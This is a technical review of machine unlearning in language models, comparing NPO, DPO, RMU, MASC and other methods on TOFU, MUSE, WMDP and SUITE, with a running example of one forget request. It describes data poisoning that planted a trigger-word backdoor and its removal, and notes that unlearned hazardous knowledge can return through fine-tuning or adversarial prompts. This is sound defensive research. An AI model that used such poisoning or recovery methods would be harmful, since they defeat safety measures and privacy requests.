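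A model can assign a passage a lower probability and still retain the facts in it, as Fan and colleagues' results on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and books, show. After NPO was applied to a set of news articles, the model's score for reciting them fell from 58 to 3, far below the retrained model's 21. But its score on questions about their content fell only from 63 to 57, while the retrained model scored 33. SimNPO reduced the question score to 45. Both methods mostly suppressed the wording but left many of the facts. The forget sets were large, and Fan and colleagues did not test SimNPO on one example.

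### Adding a replacement answer

NPO lowers the probability of one answer but doesn't specify a replacement. Some methods restore the preferred answer that Zhang and colleagues dropped from DPO, using either a refusal such as "I don't know" or an invented alternative. The first DPO update then combines gradient ascent on the forget answer's loss with equally weighted ordinary training on the replacement.

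Suppose the replacement is "She is a baker in Lisbon". The words "She is a" follow the same text in both answers, so their gradients cancel exactly, and the update comes only from "lawyer" and "baker" onward. This avoids some of the waste in plain gradient ascent, which also lowers the probability of "She" and "is". The word "in" does not cancel, because it follows "lawyer" in one answer and "baker" in the other. This example shows only that "baker" should become more likely relative to "lawyer" after this question and these three words. Nothing in the pair indicates that Maya Taylor's profession is private regardless of wording.

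A refusal differs from the forget answer at the first word, so training can reduce the loss substantially by making "I" more likely than "She" as the first word. If someone then gets the model to begin with "She is a", "lawyer" might be nearly as likely to follow as before. Opening with "I" also fits almost any question, so the model can start refusing unrelated questions. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model trained with DPO on refusals answered "I don't know that" when asked for the first president of the United States, even though its training included a retain loss.

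Invented alternatives are harder to produce. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Distribution Preference Optimization* that good ones often require domain knowledge or carefully designed prompts. They tested AltPO, a method that generates plausible alternatives, by asking the trained model which language a fictional author writes in. It replied that English was "the usual medium" for her books, which was the fact it was supposed to forget.

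*CiPO* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning, keeps the alternative answer fixed but replaces the rejected answer each round with the current model's reply to the forget question. If Maya Taylor's model moved from "lawyer" to "solicitor", the next round would make "solicitor" less likely. One example can therefore yield several rejected answers, although all come from the same question.

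### When both answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability drops further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred answer's probability. Some of their experiments trained on a single prompt, which makes them unusually relevant here.

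Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned three models, with about one to eight billion parameters, to give one-word answers. They then ran 100 DPO steps on one randomly chosen prompt with β = 0.1. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected answers were single tokens such as "No" and "Never". They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

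The preferred token's probability dropped by an average of 0.21 to 0.96, depending on the pair of tokens. The largest drop came from training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", where the probability of "Yes" went from 0.99 to 0.03. This is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all the probability had moved to lower-case "yes", with or without a leading space. The figures also give the largest fall between any two points in a run, which may be larger than the net change.

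The pair "No" and "Never" produced a reversal in the smallest model, OLMo-1B. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. The reversal was temporary, but a single-example request may well stop before it fades, since Jang and colleagues' ascent runs took between 4 and 14 steps. The step counts are only roughly comparable because Razin and colleagues used a much lower learning rate and a different optimizer.

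Their explanation starts from the last layer, which holds a vector for each vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the model's internal state. If training can move that state freely, a DPO step moves it along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. Every other token's logit then rises or falls depending on how its vector aligns with that difference.

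Suppose the vectors have two components, the first for professions and the second for law. "Lawyer" is (1, 1) and "baker" is (1, −0.5), so the profession component cancels and the difference is (0, −1.5). The step then raises the logit of an unrelated token at (0, −2) four times as much as that of "baker" (3 versus 0.75, up to a common factor). The more the two answers have in common, the less the step favors the preferred answer itself.

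For unlearning, this is often tolerable. The model does not need to answer "baker" when asked about Maya Taylor, and "solicitor", whose vector is presumably close to that of "lawyer", should become less likely too. The risk is greater with refusals. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. For most of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, so making the rejected one less likely also made the preferred one less likely. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers prevented the drop.

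To predict displacement in longer answers, Razin and colleagues sum the model's internal states over each answer and take the dot product of the two sums. They then subtract the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum to get a score. Across subsets of a large preference dataset, a higher score was associated with a larger drop in the preferred answers' probability. High scores were common when the rejected answer was longer than the preferred one, as it would be if "I don't know" were preferred over a 200-token passage. Computing the score requires no training, so someone with a single forget example could use it to choose among candidate replacements, though Razin and colleagues used it only to filter datasets.

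### *TOFU* results by size

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to handle larger unlearning requests than earlier methods could. They measured forget quality, the p-value of *TOFU*'s comparison with the retrained model, and counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. With 40 forget questions, some older methods passed this threshold, and NPO scored close to 1. With 200, only versions of NPO passed, and with 400, only NPO with a retain loss passed while preserving most of the model's abilities. With a carefully weighted retain loss, NPO passed even when it had to forget 90 percent of the authors.

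Qin and colleagues later repeated the comparison. The table lists forget quality, then model utility, a combined score for the model's other knowledge. Model utility was 0.62 before unlearning.

| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.000008 / 0 |
| NPO | 0.71 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.15 | 0.1 / 0.07 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
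| DPO with retain loss | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.0001 / 0.02 | 0.0000005 / 0.05 |

NPO's advantage over ascent is small at 40 questions and large at 200. This fits the derivation, because larger sets also meant more steps. Zhang and colleagues' run on 40 questions had only 12 steps, and ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth and then fell sharply. The table makes ascent look better than it is, because it reports each method at its best epoch. Finding that epoch requires comparing the model with a retrained one, which someone handling a real request would not have.

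DPO hardly reduced utility at 40 questions but nearly destroyed it at 200. If its preferred answers were refusals, as in Zhang and colleagues' version, training on a single refusal may do little harm to other answers. DPO's low forget quality would then also matter less to Maya Taylor than it appears to from the table, because a retrained model would usually guess at an answer, so a model that refuses looks different from it even when it reveals nothing.

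The scores for 40 questions are also less reliable because the test has little power on small samples. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.001 with 40 questions and 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ with 200. With one question, the test could not distinguish between any two models.

### Targeting words or whole distributions

Newer variants try to get more guidance from each forget example. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* first separates the unwanted words in an answer from the general ones. One version hides each word in turn and has a small language model, DistilBERT, guess it from the question and the rest of the answer. Words it guesses correctly are classed as general. Another version has ChatGPT choose the unwanted words. For Maya Taylor, these would ideally be "lawyer" and "Dubai".

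When NPO was applied only to the unwanted words, the model still lost 74 percent of its utility in the 200-question task, and its loss on the general words rose even though the objective did not target them. The paper's own method, targeted preference optimization (TPO), therefore adds ordinary training on the general words. Even a single example then provides a small retain set, though one limited to words such as "She is a".

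TPO also replaces NPO's probability ratio with the drop in each unwanted token's logit since unlearning began. This removes the slow start that NPO shares with gradient ascent. If only one token is unwanted, TPO's first step pushes its logit down by the full learning rate, however firmly the model has memorized it. However, softmax ignores a shift that affects all logits equally, so the model could reduce this part of the loss by lowering every logit together, without changing its answers.

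With 40 forget questions, selecting the unwanted words improved both the forget quality and the utility of NPO and SimNPO. One reason, according to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), is that only a few tokens carry a useful signal for forgetting, while the rest mainly add noise. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns an importance weight for each token instead of sorting words into two groups, and keeps the total weight equal to the length of the answer. The weights in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) stay similar throughout unlearning, unlike those of weighted ascent and token-wise NPO, which depend on probabilities that unlearning changes.

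When only one example is available, the choice of words adds information that the loss cannot supply. For instance, it could limit the request to Maya Taylor's profession and leave out her city. Someone still has to choose the words correctly, and no other forget examples can compensate for a mistake.

Qin and colleagues' method, DiPO, requires no word list or replacement answer. At each position in the forget answer, it takes the model's largest logits, for example the top 5 percent of the vocabulary, and builds two versions of the next-token distribution. One adds a multiple of these logits to the originals, which strengthens the top tokens, and the other subtracts it, which weakens them. DiPO then applies a DPO-style loss that moves the model toward the weakened distribution and away from the strengthened one. In a 32,000-token vocabulary, the top 5 percent is 1,600 tokens, so "solicitor"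 and "attorney" would probably become less likely along with "lawyer". NPO's loss does not directly specify what happens to such near-synonyms.

With 40 forget questions, DiPO had a forget quality of 0.99 and a utility of 0.59, compared with 0.71 and 0.58 for NPO with a retain loss. This lead is uncertain because DiPO's forget quality with 40 questions was 0.89 in a separate set of the paper's tests. The result also depended on a matching loss that applies the same two distributions in reverse to the retain set. When Qin and colleagues replaced that loss with ordinary training on the retain set, forget quality fell to 0.57, below NPO's score.

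DiPO gives the model a target for every token in the vocabulary, but only at the positions in one answer to one question.

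## How the retain data and the number of steps decide the outcome

Every forget loss described so far acts only in the training steps that include the forget example. How the training code forms batches controls how many of these steps there are and how much retain data they include. This matters little with hundreds of forget examples, but with only one it can determine whether the model unlearns anything.

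### One example among 500

Suppose the forget set contains only Maya Taylor's question and answer, and the retain set has 500 examples. The simplest arrangement shuffles all 501 together and trains on them one at a time, so the forget example supplies one step in 501, or about 0.2 percent. Larger batches don't help, because each batch averages the gradients of its examples. Another arrangement pairs each forget example with a retain example and ends the epoch when the forget examples run out. The forget example then contributes half of the gradient, but the epoch has only one step.

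| Arrangement | Steps in one epoch | Steps with the forget example | Its weight in those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, one example per step | 501 | 1 | all |
| One pool, batches of 8 | 63 | 1 | 1/8 |
| One pool, a single batch | 1 | 1 | 1/501 |
| Each forget example paired with a retain example | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Random draws, three retain examples per forget example | 501 | about 125 | all |
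| Forget example repeated for every retain example | 500 | 500 | 1/2 |

"One epoch" can therefore mean anything from one forget step to 500. Jang and colleagues, who used no retain data, needed 4 to 14 steps to remove one passage. Their learning rate and optimizer won't suit every model, but by that range most of these arrangements take too few steps and the last two take far too many.

A large retain set does not have to dilute the forget example. The usual objective adds a forget loss to λ times a retain loss, and each loss is an average over its own set. With λ = 1 and 500 retain examples, the single forget example counts as much as all the retain examples together. Pooling the two sets into one average over 501 examples has the same effect as setting λ to 500.

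### The single-example test in *RePAIR*

The strongest evidence that gradient methods fail on one example comes from Rachapudi and colleagues. They took 1,000 biology questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and trained Llama-3-8B to answer them in free text. In their main test, they split the questions evenly into a forget set and a retain set and ran each baseline method for two epochs. For the single-example test, they cut the forget set to one question and ran the baselines for one epoch.

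Rachapudi and colleagues compared six baselines with their own methods, STAMP and STAMP-LR, which make closed-form edits that steer the model toward a refusal. Three of the baselines are gradient ascent, NPO and weighted gradient ascent (WGA). The fourth, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on forget text toward a random vector. FLAT trains the model to prefer a template reply over the forget answer and uses no retain data. ASU trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the text.

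Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the forget questions, accuracy on the retain questions and perplexity on a collection of short stories. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | 500 forget questions | 1 forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.30 / 78.50 / 5.90 | not given |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 73.27 / 11.27 | 100 / 42.17 / 6.02 |
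| NPO | 0.00 / 71.37 / 9.27 | 100 / 48.93 / 5.45 |
| RMU | 0.00 / 74.63 / 7.10 | 100 / 39.27 / 6.25 |
| FLAT | 0.01 / 73.92 / 8.36 | 100 / 51.63 / 6.05 |
| WGA | 2.10 / 70.17 / 11.99 | 100 / 44.51 / 6.13 |
| ASU | 0.90 / 68.39 / 7.91 | 100 / 53.12 / 5.48 |
| STAMP | 0.00 / 70.13 / 6.55 | 0.00 / 70.13 / 6.55 |
| STAMP-LR | 0.00 / 73.27 / 7.00 | 0.00 / 73.27 / 7.00 |

Rachapudi and colleagues attribute the six failures to the retain set overwhelming the gradient signal from a single example. The pooled arrangement would have this effect, but the results fit the explanation poorly.

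With one question, accuracy can only be 0 or 100 percent. A method could halve the probability of the answer and still score 100 if that answer remained the most likely one. The six scores of 100 are also less than six separate pieces of evidence, because they presumably all concern the same question. Rachapudi and colleagues do not mention repeating the test with other questions.

The two tests also differ in how often the model encounters forget data. Two epochs over 500 questions give it 1,000 encounters, while one epoch over one question may give it only one. Jang and colleagues' fastest run took four steps with no retain data, so one step would probably fail whatever the size of the retain set. Rachapudi and colleagues do not report the learning rate, batch size or how they mixed forget and retain examples, and they provide no link to their code. Readers therefore cannot tell how many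 forget steps the baselines took.

FLAT's failure is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The paper describes FLAT as needing only forget data, so unless the experiments added a retain loss, there was nothing to overwhelm the forget signal. Running too few steps would explain FLAT's score as well as it explains the other methods' scores.

Accuracy on the retain questions was between 39 and 53 percent, which is harder to explain. If retain gradients had dominated the training, it should have stayed near 78.5 percent or risen. With gradient ascent, it was 73.27 percent after removing 500 answers but only 42.17 percent after failing to remove one. A learning rate that was far too high could cause such a drop, but it would normally raise perplexity as well, and perplexity for all six baselines stayed within half a point of the original 5.90. The single-example results include no figures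 for the unmodified model, so the baselines may have started from a lower accuracy.

STAMP's retain accuracy and perplexity are the same in the single-example test as in the main test, and so are STAMP-LR's. STAMP computes its edit from the model's activations on the forget examples, so an edit based on one question should differ from an edit based on 500. All four figures are unlikely to match to two decimal places by chance. Rachapudi and colleagues may have carried them over from the main test. If so, nobody knows how much a single-example STAMP edit damages the rest of the model. The zero on the forget question may still be a real measurement.

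Too few steps is the simpler explanation for the baselines' scores of 100, but the experiment does not confirm it. Jang and colleagues' 15 successful runs don't confirm it either, because they combined enough steps with no retain data. A decisive test would use ten or twenty forget steps on the single question alongside the retain data, but Rachapudi and colleagues report no such run.

### Fewer examples, same number of steps

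Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, shrank the forget set and trained for more epochs to compensate. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. Their experiments also used WMDP, where the standard forget set for biology has 600 articles and RMU normally goes through them once. They drew random subsets of 60, 30 and 6 articles and trained RMU on them for 10, 20 and 100 epochs respectively, so every RMU run processed 600 articles, counting repeats. Every NPO run processed about 560.

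The test used multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Before unlearning, the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B-β answered 64.7 percent correctly. RMU reduced this to 30.5 percent with all 600 articles and to an average of 28.0 percent with 30 articles. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 58.5 percent to 57.5 percent with 600 articles and 56.7 percent with 30. With RMU, even six articles came close to the full set's result, while NPO needed about 30.

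Small subsets had this effect only in long runs. With six articles, RMU needed more than 70 epochs, or at least 420 article readings, which is not far below the 600 in the standard run. If Pal and colleagues had kept to the standard single epoch, they would have found that small forget sets do not work, much as Rachapudi and colleagues did.

The number of readings did not have to match the full run exactly. When Pal and colleagues used NPO to remove the text of the Harry Potter books, they trained on 5 percent of the forget set for eight epochs, which gave 40 percent of the readings in the full run. The recitation score still fell to zero. A retrained model scored 14, so the full run probably continued well after it could have stopped.

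Six articles can stand in for 600, seemingly because they contain much of the field's vocabulary and RMU disrupts the model's processing of text that uses it. Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words related to biology, chemistry and disease in each subset, deleted all the other words, and ran RMU on what remained for 300 epochs. This achieved most of the effect of using the intact articles. When given the start of a biology passage, the resulting model continued with strings such as "were, and, and, were". Models trained on the 5 percent subset or the full set also produced nonsense.

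This kind of forgetting would work badly in Maya Taylor's case. Her example has only a few distinctive words, and two of them, "lawyer" and "Dubai", appear in many harmless sentences. Long training on her example might well damage the model's answers about lawyers and Dubai as well as its answers about her.

Pal and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on correlations among the forget articles and would shrink considerably if the articles were independent. In their comparison of selection methods on WMDP, three more elaborate ways of choosing the subset did little better than random choice, as one would expect if the articles were largely interchangeable. But on a set of news stories, the outcome depended heavily on which stories were drawn. With 5 percent of the stories, RMU lowered the score on questions about the content to an average of 13, but the standard deviation across five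 random subsets was 17, and someone with a single example can't average over several draws.

Forgetting based on a small subset may also be easier to undo. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO-treated models on up to 600 math problems or news items, the models began to recover the hazardous knowledge. In some settings, those that had unlearned from small subsets recovered it faster and more fully. Adversarial prompts, however, recovered about as much from the models trained on 5 or 10 percent of the articles as from the model trained on all of them. Recovery through fine-tuning is another risk for the pooled arrangement, where an average of 250 retain steps follow the one forget step in a shuffled epoch. Those steps could partly restore the answer even though none of them contains it.

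### When variety matters more than repetition

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *RapidUn* that forgetting did get weaker with fewer examples. They first taught Llama-3-8B an unwanted habit by adding about 800 poisoned examples to its fine-tuning data. Each had a trigger in the question, such as the word "aloha", and an unrelated piece of science fiction as the answer. For example, a question about restaurants in Las Vegas was answered with a description of the moon as an alien metropolis. The forget set contained some of these examples, and the test measured how often triggers in new questions still produced science fiction. Before unlearning, the rate was 84 percent for triggers from the training data and 46 percent for new variants of them.

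Zhao and colleagues tried forget sets of 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples with a fixed retain set of 120, repeating each run with three random seeds. As the forget set grew, gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set lowered the rate for familiar triggers to 39, 31, 25 and 19 percent. Their own method, RapidUn, lowered it to 24, 19, 15 and 13 percent. Perplexity on clean text hardly varied with the size of the forget set.

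The number of steps explains little of this trend. Zhao and colleagues trained for two epochs, one example at a time, and drew three retain examples for every forget example. If an epoch has as many draws as there are examples in the two sets, ten forget examples together get about 65 steps and 80 get about 100, which is only about 1.5 times as many steps for eight times as many examples. Each forget example appears six or seven times in the smallest set and once or twice in the largest. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from seeing different questions and triggers.

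By the same arithmetic, a single forget example with 120 retain examples would get about 60 steps, so this way of drawing examples removes the dilution. Zhao and colleagues did not test unlearning with only one example, but their trend suggests that it would remove less of the habit than ten examples did. The model might only learn to stop giving one science-fiction answer to one question about Las Vegas.

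On *TOFU*, by contrast, Lizzo and Heck (2026) found in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* that larger forget sets were harder for gradient ascent and NPO, as in Qin and colleagues' comparison. With Llama 3, forgetting 40 questions by gradient ascent hardly changed the model's utility, but forgetting 200 or 400 reduced it to zero. NPO's forget quality fell from 0.79 with 40 questions to 0.03 with 400.

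Unlearning did not get harder with larger forget sets for every method Lizzo and Heck tested, although they describe difficulty as rising steadily with size. FLAT's forget quality rose slightly as the forget set grew, from 0.05 to 0.08, at almost constant utility. UNLEARN, their own method, which removes directions in the weights associated with the forget set, scored between 0.26 and 0.32 at all three sizes. The statistical test also has low power on small sets, which makes 40 questions look easier to unlearn than they are. *TOFU* runs usually fix the number of epochs, so larger sets bring more steps, and the extra steps alone could explain the collapse under gradient ascent.

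These four studies seem to contradict one another because they hold different things constant and test different things.

| Study | Forget set | Held roughly constant | Tested on | Effect of a smaller forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachapudi and colleagues | 500 or 1 question | epochs | the forget questions | six methods fail |
| Pal and colleagues | 600 to 6 articles | total readings | other questions in the field | little change |
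| Zhao and colleagues | 80 to 10 examples | share of forget steps | new questions with triggers | weaker forgetting |
| Lizzo and Heck | 400 to 40 questions | probably epochs | the forget questions | easier for ascent and NPO |

One would expect the opposite trends in *TOFU* and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, because each additional question in *TOFU* is another fact to remove, while each additional example in the experiment is more evidence about the same habit. Repeating the remaining examples can make up for missing ones only to the extent that they resemble each other, as the WMDP articles seem to.

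If Maya Taylor tests the result only by repeating her original question, one example covers the whole test, and the training mainly needs enough steps. If she also asks for lawyers in Dubai, more steps on the same sentence add no information about that request and may do harm. Six hundred passes of gradient ascent over a six-word answer would continue long after the answer had become improbable, which is when most of the damage occurs.

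### Giving the forget example more weight

The easiest fix for dilution is to average the forget and retain losses separately, or to sample forget examples more often than their share of the data. With very small sets, random sampling can miss the forget example entirely. With one forget example, three retain examples and Zhao and colleagues' sampling ratio, two epochs have eight draws, and the probability that none of them is the forget example is (3/4)⁸, or about 10 percent.

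Another option is to keep the pool and multiply the forget loss, in this case by 500. With plain gradient steps this would restore the balance between the two losses, but Adam's rescaling limits the effect. At the usual settings, an isolated gradient, however large, can move a parameter by at most about three times the learning rate in that step. Adam also averages gradients over several steps, so the parameter keeps moving afterward, but only by about thirty times the learning rate in total. Many training programs also cap the length of the whole gradient, which limits the multiplier's effect further. A large multiplier is therefore a poor substitute for more steps. It also relies on a gradient computed before the model has changed, whereas repeated steps can adjust to the effects of earlier ones.

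Multipliers work better when the forget data appear repeatedly. With 40 forget examples, Zhao and colleagues raised the strength of RapidUn's forget loss from 0.25 to 4 times that of the retain loss. The rate of science-fiction answers to familiar triggers fell from 28 to 12 percent, while perplexity on clean text rose from 44.4 to 46.8. Most of that drop had occurred by the time the two losses were equal in strength, when the rate was 15 percent and perplexity was 44.6.

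RapidUn also gives each example its own weight. Before training, it estimates how strongly each example in the forget and retain sets influences every other. A forget example gets more weight if it mainly influences other forget examples and less if it influences the retain set. RapidUn then scales the weights so that they average 1 within each set. With only one forget example, its weight is therefore always 1, so weighting the forget set has no effect.

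Only the weights on the retain examples remain. When Zhao and colleagues weighted just those examples in their 40-example setting, perplexity fell from 45.3 to 44.4, but the rate for familiar triggers fell only from 25 to 24 percent. Weighting just the forget examples lowered that rate to 16 percent. RapidUn's advantage would probably mostly disappear with a single example, even though it was largest with the smallest forget set in the sweep.

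### Stopping when the answer loses its lead

A method that decides for itself when to stop does not need a fixed number of epochs. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* presents one called MASC. At each position in the forget answer, MASC compares the logit of the original token, z_y, with those of the k most likely alternatives. In its simplest form, the margin between them is

m = z_y − log Σ_v e^(z_v)

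where the sum runs over the k alternatives. A margin of zero means that the original token is exactly as likely as all the alternatives together. The forget loss for the token is

max(0, m − τ + s) / s

where τ is the highest acceptable margin and s is a small positive allowance that makes the training continue slightly past it. While the loss is positive, the push on the original token's logit has a constant size of 1/s. Once the margin falls to τ − s, the push is zero.

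This removes the slow start of gradient ascent. A token with a probability of 0.999 and one competitor has a margin of about 6.9. With τ = 0, s = 1 and a step size of 1, each step lowers the token's logit by 1 and raises the competitor's by 1, so the margin shrinks by 2. After four steps the token is less likely than its competitor and the push stops. Gradient ascent would need about 500 steps under the same assumptions. MASC also pushes "in" and "Dubai" equally until each is no longer the most likely token in its position.

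MASC also uses these margins to determine when to stop training. It tracks the share of tokens in 8 to 16 of the forget examples whose margin is still above τ, and returns the first model for which this share is no higher than a chosen tolerance. This requires only the model's logits on the forget examples, whereas Jang and colleagues' stopping rule required a comparison with thousands of unseen passages. A separate retain loss keeps the model's predictions on retain data close to the original ones, so the forget examples don't have to be mixed with a larger set of retain data.

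With 400 *TOFU* questions and Llama-2-7B, MASC stopped after an average of 80 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.5 across five runs. It took 88 seconds, compared with 307 for gradient ascent and 542 for SimNPO. The model's utility was 0.67, slightly above its original 0.63. However, forget quality was only 3 × 10⁻⁷, which means the statistical test still easily distinguished the model from a retrained one. The other methods had even lower forget quality. MASC did more harm on the MUSE news articles, where the score on questions about retained articles fell to 23, compared with 55 for a retrained model.

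Raising k, the number of alternatives, from 10 to 1,000 made MASC stop after 74 steps instead of 82, and its answers to the forget questions shared considerably more wording with the originals. A larger group of alternatives has a larger combined probability, so the original token doesn't have to lose as much probability to meet the condition. The stopping rule doesn't transfer to other methods. When SimNPO and a version of gradient ascent with a retain loss trained on the same amount of forget data, the share of tokens above the threshold stayed close to its starting value, so neither would have stopped early.

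The smallest forget set in these tests had far more than one example. With only one, MASC would have to monitor the same example it trains on, which is enough to check whether each token of that particular answer has become no more likely than its alternatives combined. Such a token has a probability of at most one half, so if n tokens meet this condition, the probability of the exact answer is at most 0.5ⁿ. With a tolerance of 20 percent, a run on "She is a lawyer in Dubai" could end once five of the six words met the condition. The probability of the full sentence would then be at most about 3 percent, but the sixth word might be "lawyer". A tolerance of zero would require all six words to meet the condition, though the bound would still cover only that exact sentence after that exact question.

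## What one example does not tell the algorithm

With enough steps and a sensible stopping rule, training can probably stop a model from giving the original answer to Maya Taylor's question. But her one example does not show which other questions the model should no longer answer, such as whether she ever appears in court, or which it should still answer, such as those about other people called Taylor.

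In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this an asymmetric generalization problem. The model has to forget the same few facts for every question that leads to them, while retaining everything else it has learned, which nobody can list. In their view, the retain set in effect defines the forget set, because only the retain examples show where forgetting should stop.

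### Questions on both sides of the boundary

Peleg and colleagues built a benchmark and training set called SUITE around four topics: the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts for the model to forget. The table shows the main kinds of question for the Challenger topic.

| Kind of question | Example | The model should |
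|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | forget |
| Reversed | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | forget |
| Indirect | How many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? | forget |
| Same subject, different fact | When did the shuttle Challenger first fly? | retain |
| Same form | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m? | retain |
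| Same word | How deep is the Challenger Deep? | retain |
| General knowledge | In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated? | retain |

The retain questions on related subjects form 16 tiers. The closest tier is about the shuttle itself, and later tiers cover similar missions and accidents, then more distant topics. The five most distant tiers and the indirect questions appear only in the test.

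Each forget question also has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. One language model wrote the versions for training and another wrote those for the test. A third judges the answers, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any of its questions elicits it. The rule is strict, but it suits privacy requests because a stranger needs only one successful question to learn the fact.

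### The same facts through other questions

Peleg and colleagues first trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a narrower dataset, modeled on an earlier benchmark. It had 400 forget questions, 16 versions of each of the 25 direct questions, and its retain questions covered only the five tiers just beyond the shuttle. They then started again from the original model and trained it on SUITE's data, which had a similar number of forget questions, 450 (375 direct and 75 reversed), but a much wider range of retain questions.

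The next table includes four methods not mentioned so far. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. PDU treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints. JensUn trains the model to refuse, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' improved version of it. The first four numeric columns show the percentage of facts the model still revealed, and the last shows its accuracy on all the retain questions. Each cell gives the result for narrow training, then for SUITE training.

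| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Any question | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 0 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 → 12 | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 92 → 36 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 4 → 8 | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
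| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

After narrow training, all six methods looked successful on direct questions. With NPO, only 16 percent of the facts could be recovered by asking directly, but 96 percent could be recovered with at least one question of any kind. With RMU, the figures were 4 and 100 percent.

NPO's leaks came mainly from reversed questions. All 25 have the same answer, so a model can get every one right by remembering only which shuttle broke apart. The original model answered all 25 correctly, even though it could state only 23 of the facts directly. NPO's 96 percent is therefore too high as a measure of how many separate facts survived. A reversed question would be a better test in Maya Taylor's case, because Dubai has many lawyers and a model would be unlikely to guess her name.

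RMU also failed on indirect questions, and a likely reason is that they leave out the topic's name. Peleg and colleagues found that, after narrow training, RMU disrupted the model's answers whenever the capitalized word "Challenger" appeared, even in a puzzle about the word's letters, but not when "challenger" appeared in lower case. Even after training on SUITE's more varied data, RMU left 68 percent of the facts recoverable through direct or indirect questions, and all of them recoverable through at least one question of any kind.

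SUITE training cut NPO's worst case from 96 to 12 percent. Most of the improvement was on reversed questions, which SUITE includes in its training data. Results on indirect questions, which it does not include, also improved somewhat.

The comparison somewhat favors SUITE. Peleg and colleagues chose the settings for the SUITE-trained models by their scores on SUITE's test questions, and the settings for the narrowly trained models by their scores on the narrower test. But this can't explain most of NPO's improvement, because the worst case was between 4 and 44 percent in all seven settings they report for NPO with SUITE data.

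### Where forgetting stops

The narrower test also hid over-forgetting, because its retain questions were rewordings of those in the training data. On these questions, NPO seemed to improve the model, raising its accuracy from 28 to 77 percent. But on new questions from the same five tiers, accuracy fell from 36 to 21 percent. Training with the retain loss had taught the model the answers to particular questions without protecting similar knowledge. JensUn, JensUn++ and RMU did better on the new questions, scoring between 32 and 38 percent. Peleg and colleagues note that these three methods train the model to imitate the original model on the retain data, whereas the others train it on the correct answers.

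No method preserved the model's knowledge of the facts closest to the disaster. The original model answered 44 percent of the questions about the shuttle's other history. After narrow training, this fell to 16 percent with NPO, 12 percent with PDU and zero with the other four methods. JensUn++, one of those four, removed 24 of the 25 target facts. It may have taught the model to refuse anything connected with the Challenger, which would also explain why it succeeded on reversed and indirect questions that it had never trained on.

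With SUITE's data, which include retain questions about the shuttle itself, JensUn++ kept this score at 36 percent and still removed all 25 facts. The 25 direct questions could have come from a request to forget either the disaster or the shuttle, so the algorithm needed retain examples to distinguish the two.

A single question about Maya Taylor is consistent with even more unlearning requests. To narrow them down, someone could add retain questions with the same form, such as "What does Serena Williams do?", or with the same word, such as "Where did the Maya build their cities?" Retain questions about Maya Taylor herself would be the hardest to choose, because only she knows which other facts she wants the model to keep.

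Some kinds of retain question matter more than others. When Peleg and colleagues removed the same-form, same-word or general-knowledge questions from JensUn++'s training data, overall retain accuracy fell from 50.5 percent to between 48.5 and 50.0 percent, and no forgotten facts returned. They did not try removing only the questions about the shuttle.

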